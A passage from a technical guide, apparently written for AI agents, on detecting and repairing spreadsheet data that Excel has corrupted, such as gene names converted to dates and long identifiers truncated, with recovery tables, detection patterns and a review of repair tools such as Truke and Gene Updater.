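| 16-digit numbers ending in 0, or 18-digit numbers ending in 000 | Excel's 15-digit limit | the issuer counts in tens or thousands |
| Far fewer different account numbers than customers | lost digits have made numbers equal | customers share accounts |
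| Both text and numbers | Excel converted only some values | the column really is mixed |
| Dates or five-digit numbers among names | names converted to dates | the numbers are identifiers |
| No date with a day above 12 | swapped day and month | the file covers only the start of each month |

Several of these signs become stronger with more rows. Among random 18-digit numbers, one in a thousand ends in 000, so the chance that three all do is one in a billion. Among random 16-digit numbers, one in ten ends in 0, so it takes nine numbers all ending in 0 to reach the same odds.

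Storing a number as a double can change its last digits. If a program prints an 18-digit double in full, the result is always a multiple of 16, because neighbouring doubles in this range are at least 16 apart. An odd number such as 348555896224571969 therefore can't be a double printed in full.

If Excel has swapped day and month, the stored day is really the month, so it is never above 12. Ten correct dates spread over a year would all fall on or before the 12th of the month only about once in 11,000 cases.

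For gene lists, Ziemann and colleagues suggest copying the column into a new sheet and sorting it. Excel sorts numbers, including dates, above text, so converted names appear at the top. They use a copy because sorting one column of the original could separate the names from their data. An agent can check for converted names without sorting by counting the cells of each type in the column.

Neither method finds a converted name that has since become text. If an agent reads a damaged workbook as text and writes the result to a new one, a cell may contain the string "46267", which sorts among the gene names. Finding it requires a search for strings of digits like this one.

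### Search patterns and false alarms

The first published search script, in *Mistaken Identifiers*, prints every line that contains either a digit, a hyphen and a month abbreviation, as in 2-Sep, or a number in scientific notation, such as 2.31E+13. The script would miss the same date written as Sep-02, 2026-09-02 or the serial number 46267.

It can also flag undamaged text when a pattern matches part of a longer word. In a table of chemicals, for instance, a pattern that matches "1-oct" would also match 1-octanol. Requiring the pattern to match the whole cell avoids this.

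Ziemann and colleagues added more date formats and searched only columns that appeared to contain genes. Real dates in a date column therefore don't cause false alarms. The scripts need lists of known gene names to find the gene columns (Ziemann, 2016, *Gene Name Errors Screen*).

The restriction can also make the scan miss damaged files. The 2016 scan recognised a gene column by its first 20 rows. If someone had sorted a large damaged table in Excel, the converted names would be at the top, and those 20 rows might contain only dates, so the scan would skip one of the worst files. Ziemann and colleagues acknowledge that it could also miss gene lists that run across a row.

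The manual check in the earlier scan found ten false positives alongside the 987 damaged files. In the later scan, Abeysooriya and colleagues rejected 50 of 5,136 flagged files as false positives. They describe their share of false positives as slightly higher, but it was about 1 percent in both scans. These figures don't show how many damaged files the scans missed, because nobody checked the unflagged files by hand.

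The later scan also flagged any five-digit number in a gene column. As Excel dates, five-digit numbers run from May 1927 to October 2173, so the pattern is very broad. Abeysooriya and colleagues tested the pattern on 340 affected files containing such numbers. In 292 of them (85.9 percent), the numbers matched dates in March or September, the months of the MARCH and SEPT genes. About 17 percent of random dates would fall in those two months.

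Some conversions fit none of these patterns. Abeysooriya and colleagues could only guess why they found the number 3002 where the neighbouring column indicated the gene *Inf2*, and a 7 in place of *P2RY1*.

#### An example of a false alarm

Suppose a gene column contains the number 55016. A scan like the 2021 one would flag it because it has five digits. As an Excel date, it is 16 August 2050.

The year is suspect because Excel gives a converted name the current year, so a file from 2026 should contain dates in 2026 or earlier. August is also unlikely in an English-language copy of Excel, since none of the commonly affected human gene names begins with "Aug".

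According to the entry *MARCHF1 membrane associated ring-CH-type finger 1* in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), 55016 is the database's number for the human gene MARCHF1, formerly called MARCH1. So somebody had entered the gene's number instead of its symbol, and Excel had not converted anything.

The month and day alone can mislead. NCBI's number for the mouse gene Mtarc1 is 66112, according to Mouse Genome Informatics' *Mtarc1 Gene Detail*. Read as a spreadsheet date, 66112 is 1 January 2081, so someone who ignores the year could mistake it for a converted JAN1.

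An agent can reduce such alarms by searching for narrower ranges. The commonly affected human gene names correspond to March 1–11, September 1–12, 14 and 15, and December 1. In a file converted in 2026, these dates are stored as the numbers 46082 to 46092, 46266 to 46277, 46279, 46280 and 46357. A narrow search misses gene names from other species and values converted in other years, so it is better for ranking suspicious values than for declaring a column clean.

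### What an agent can recover

*Mistaken Identifiers* describes the conversion of names to dates and numbers as irreversible, but sometimes only one original could have produced the stored value.

| Original | Stored value | Recovery without the source |
|---|---|---|
| 02134 | 2134 | yes, if every code has five digits |
| 00123 | 123 | no, if the codes vary in length |
| SEPT2 | 2 September 2026 | yes, if only one gene name fits |
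| MARCH1 | 1 March 2026 | only with help from another column |
| 2310009E13 | 23100090000000000000 | yes, if the identifier's format is known |
| 348555896224571969 | 348555896224571000 | no |
| 03/04/2026, day first | 4 March 2026 | yes, if the agent can identify every swapped row |
| 1.234 | 1234 | only if every value had three decimals |
| 01-1 | 1 January 2026 | no, because 1-1 gives the same date |
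| NA (Namibia) | empty cell | only with help from another column |

Padding with leading zeros works for fixed-width codes, but the agent should use it only where the width is certain. In a customer list with several countries, it can pad the US ZIP codes to five digits and leave the other codes alone. If the list has a city column, the agent can check the padded codes against it, since 02134 should belong to an address in Boston.

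#### Clone identifiers

The agent can restore the clone identifier 2310009E13 from the number 23,100,090,000,000,000,000 because no other identifier made of seven digits, an E and two more digits equals that number. If the first seven digits end in a zero, several identifiers can equal the same number, as 2610100E13 and 0261010E14 do, and the agent needs a catalogue of existing clones to choose between them.

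Recovering a converted identifier also requires the stored value. If someone has saved the sheet as CSV, the file may contain only 2.31E+19, which matches more than 10,000 possible identifiers.

#### Long numbers

The agent can't recover the last three digits of the account number from the converted value, so it needs the source. Payment card numbers with 16 digits are an exception, because the agent can calculate the lost check digit from the other fifteen. For example, it can restore 4111111111111110 to 4111111111111111. But the restored digit can no longer be used to check the others for mistakes, because it was calculated from them.

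#### Swapped dates

If Excel has read a column of day-first dates as month-first, the agent can swap the day and month back in every date cell, then convert the remaining text cells as day-first dates.

This still works if someone has already converted the text cells correctly. Those cells have days above 12, whereas a swapped date never does, so the agent can swap only the dates with a day of 12 or lower:

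```python
if cell.is_date and cell.value.day <= 12:
    d = cell.value
    cell.value = d.replace(month=d.day, day=d.month)
```

The method fails if someone has added correct dates to the column since the import. A new row dated 4 March looks the same as an old row whose date was changed from 3 April, unless another column shows when each row was added. Running the code a second time also undoes the repair, so the agent should record the first run.

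#### Amounts

If German Excel has turned the weights 1.234, 2.500 and 12.750 into whole numbers, dividing the column by 1,000 restores them. But if some of the original weights had no decimals, the agent can't tell whether 1234 was originally 1.234 or 1234.

In the opposite case, US settings turn a German amount of 1.234 euros into slightly more than one euro, and the decimals show that the value needs multiplying by 1,000. An amount of 12.000 euros becomes 12, which has no decimals to show the error and looks like an ordinary small payment.

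### Genes that share a date

The old symbols MARCH1 and MARC1 belong to different genes, but both become 1 March. MARCH1 is now MARCHF1, and its protein reduces the number of certain immune-system molecules on the surface of cells. MARC1 is now MTARC1 and codes for a protein in mitochondria. MARCH2 and MARC2 likewise both become 2 March. NCBI's *MTARC2 mitochondrial amidoxime reducing component 2* lists MARC2 as an earlier name for MTARC2.

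Another column can often show which gene a converted date refers to. In human data, a row with 1 March refers to MARCHF1 if it also lists the identifier HGNC:26077 or chromosome 4. The same ambiguity exists in mouse data, where March1 is an old name for Marchf1. Marchf1 is on chromosome 8, according to Mouse Genome Informatics' *Marchf1 Gene Detail*, while Mtarc1 is on chromosome 1.

Without such a column, row order may help identify the original value. In an alphabetical list, MARC1 comes before MARCH1, so the first of two cells with 1 March was probably MARC1. If the list contains only one such cell, the order may not help.

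### How Truke and Gene Updater repair names

Truke and Gene Updater are web tools that turn dates back into gene names. Truke uses a dictionary that maps dates to gene symbols (Mallona and Peinado, 2017). Each day, the software downloads the gene symbols and synonyms of all species from NCBI, selects those that resemble dates and works out which dates Excel would convert them to. When a user uploads a file, Truke looks up the file's dates in this dictionary.

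If only one symbol matches, Truke restores it. If several match, it marks the value as ambiguous and lists every possibility, such as SEP1 and SEP-1 for 1 September. The user can narrow the choice by restricting the dictionary to human genes.

The user should also specify the date order, although Truke can try to guess it in mixed files. The order differs even between examples in the paper. Mallona and Peinado match 09/01/2005 to SEP1 or SEP-1, which puts the month first, but 9/3/2010 to MAR9, which puts the day first.

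The Truke paper reports a test on one dataset, the list of damaged names from Ziemann and colleagues, and gives no overall accuracy. Its illustration covers 14 rows, of which Truke restored four, marked seven as ambiguous and could not recover three. Fourteen rows are too few to estimate a success rate, and the dataset's mixed date orders make it harder to repair than most.

Gene Updater uses a shorter list of human genes. Koh and colleagues list 28 old names that Excel turns into 26 different dates, because two pairs of names share a date. The gene names must be in the first column, and the tool replaces both old names and dates with the current official symbols. For the test record, it would return SEPTIN2 instead of SEPT2, which is the right gene but would not match the original file in a character-by-character comparison.

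The user has to choose the gene for 1 and 2 March. Gene Updater labels repeated dates as Mar-01_1st and Mar-01_2nd, and the user assigns a gene name to each, usually with the help of a description in the second column.

Koh and colleagues tried the tool on 28 damaged files from journals and report that it corrected 22 of them (78.6 percent). Repair was fully automatic for 15 files (54 percent of the 28), which had no ambiguous dates. The other seven had ambiguous dates, but a user could choose the names using a description column. The remaining six files had ambiguous dates and no descriptions, so their names stayed unresolved. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with the original gene lists, so 78.6 percent is the share of files the tool could fill in, and some of the names could still be wrong.

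The two papers also disagree about which date orders Truke handles. Koh and colleagues write that it handles only day/month/year, whereas Mallona and Peinado list four orders. The web version may have changed between 2017 and 2022.

An agent that can run R code may find a package easier to use than a website. The index in *HGNChelper* (Oh, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2022) comes from importing every human gene symbol into Excel and exporting the results in all available date formats. The package returns a table with each original value, whether it is a valid symbol, and a suggested replacement. By default, the suggestion is empty if the package finds no match, so an agent that copies only that column into the sheet would erase the unresolved names.

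In a test on 2,044 files that describe laboratory equipment for measuring genes, correction raised the share of valid symbols from 79 to 92 percent. Most corrections replaced outdated symbols, so the test provides little evidence of how well the package repairs dates. The package can also accept the wrong gene if its symbol is valid. For example, FHL1 is the official symbol of one gene and an old symbol for another, CFH. Oh and colleagues therefore let users supply each gene's chromosome.

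Neither a dictionary nor an index covers every conversion. Abeysooriya and colleagues found the protein name jun-1 stored as 31 May, perhaps because the spreadsheet had calculated "June minus 1". Looking up 31 May would not lead back to jun-1.

### The order of repair

Before changing anything, the agent should save a copy of the damaged workbook, because a repair can destroy evidence in the damaged cells. For example, the mix of dates and text in a column shows which dates Excel swapped, and a stored clone number has more digits than the cell displays.

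The agent should then look for the source, such as the original CSV file, a database export or an earlier version of the workbook. A CSV file exported from the damaged workbook can't serve as the source, because it contains the same errors and perhaps more. If people have edited the workbook since the import, the agent can replace only the damaged columns, matching rows by key, and keep the edits in other columns.

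If there is no source, the agent can restore values by inference, but it should record each one. For a US version of the test record, the log might look like this:

| Column | Value found | Value restored | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| postal_code | 2134 | 02134 | US code, padded to five digits |
| gene | 2 September 2026 | SEPT2 | only listed human gene for this date |
| clone | 23100090000000000000 | 2310009E13 | only identifier of this format with this value |
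| account | 348555896224571000 | none | last three digits unknown |

This log lets someone who later finds the original file check the inferred values first. For the account number, an empty cell is safer than 348555896224571000, which might belong to another customer. The damaged number remains in the log and the copy.

In an open Excel workbook, the agent must again apply the Text format before it writes the restored values. It can then run the read-back check with the repaired table as the source. A match confirms that the workbook stores the restored values as written, but a person who knows the data still needs to check the inferences behind them.
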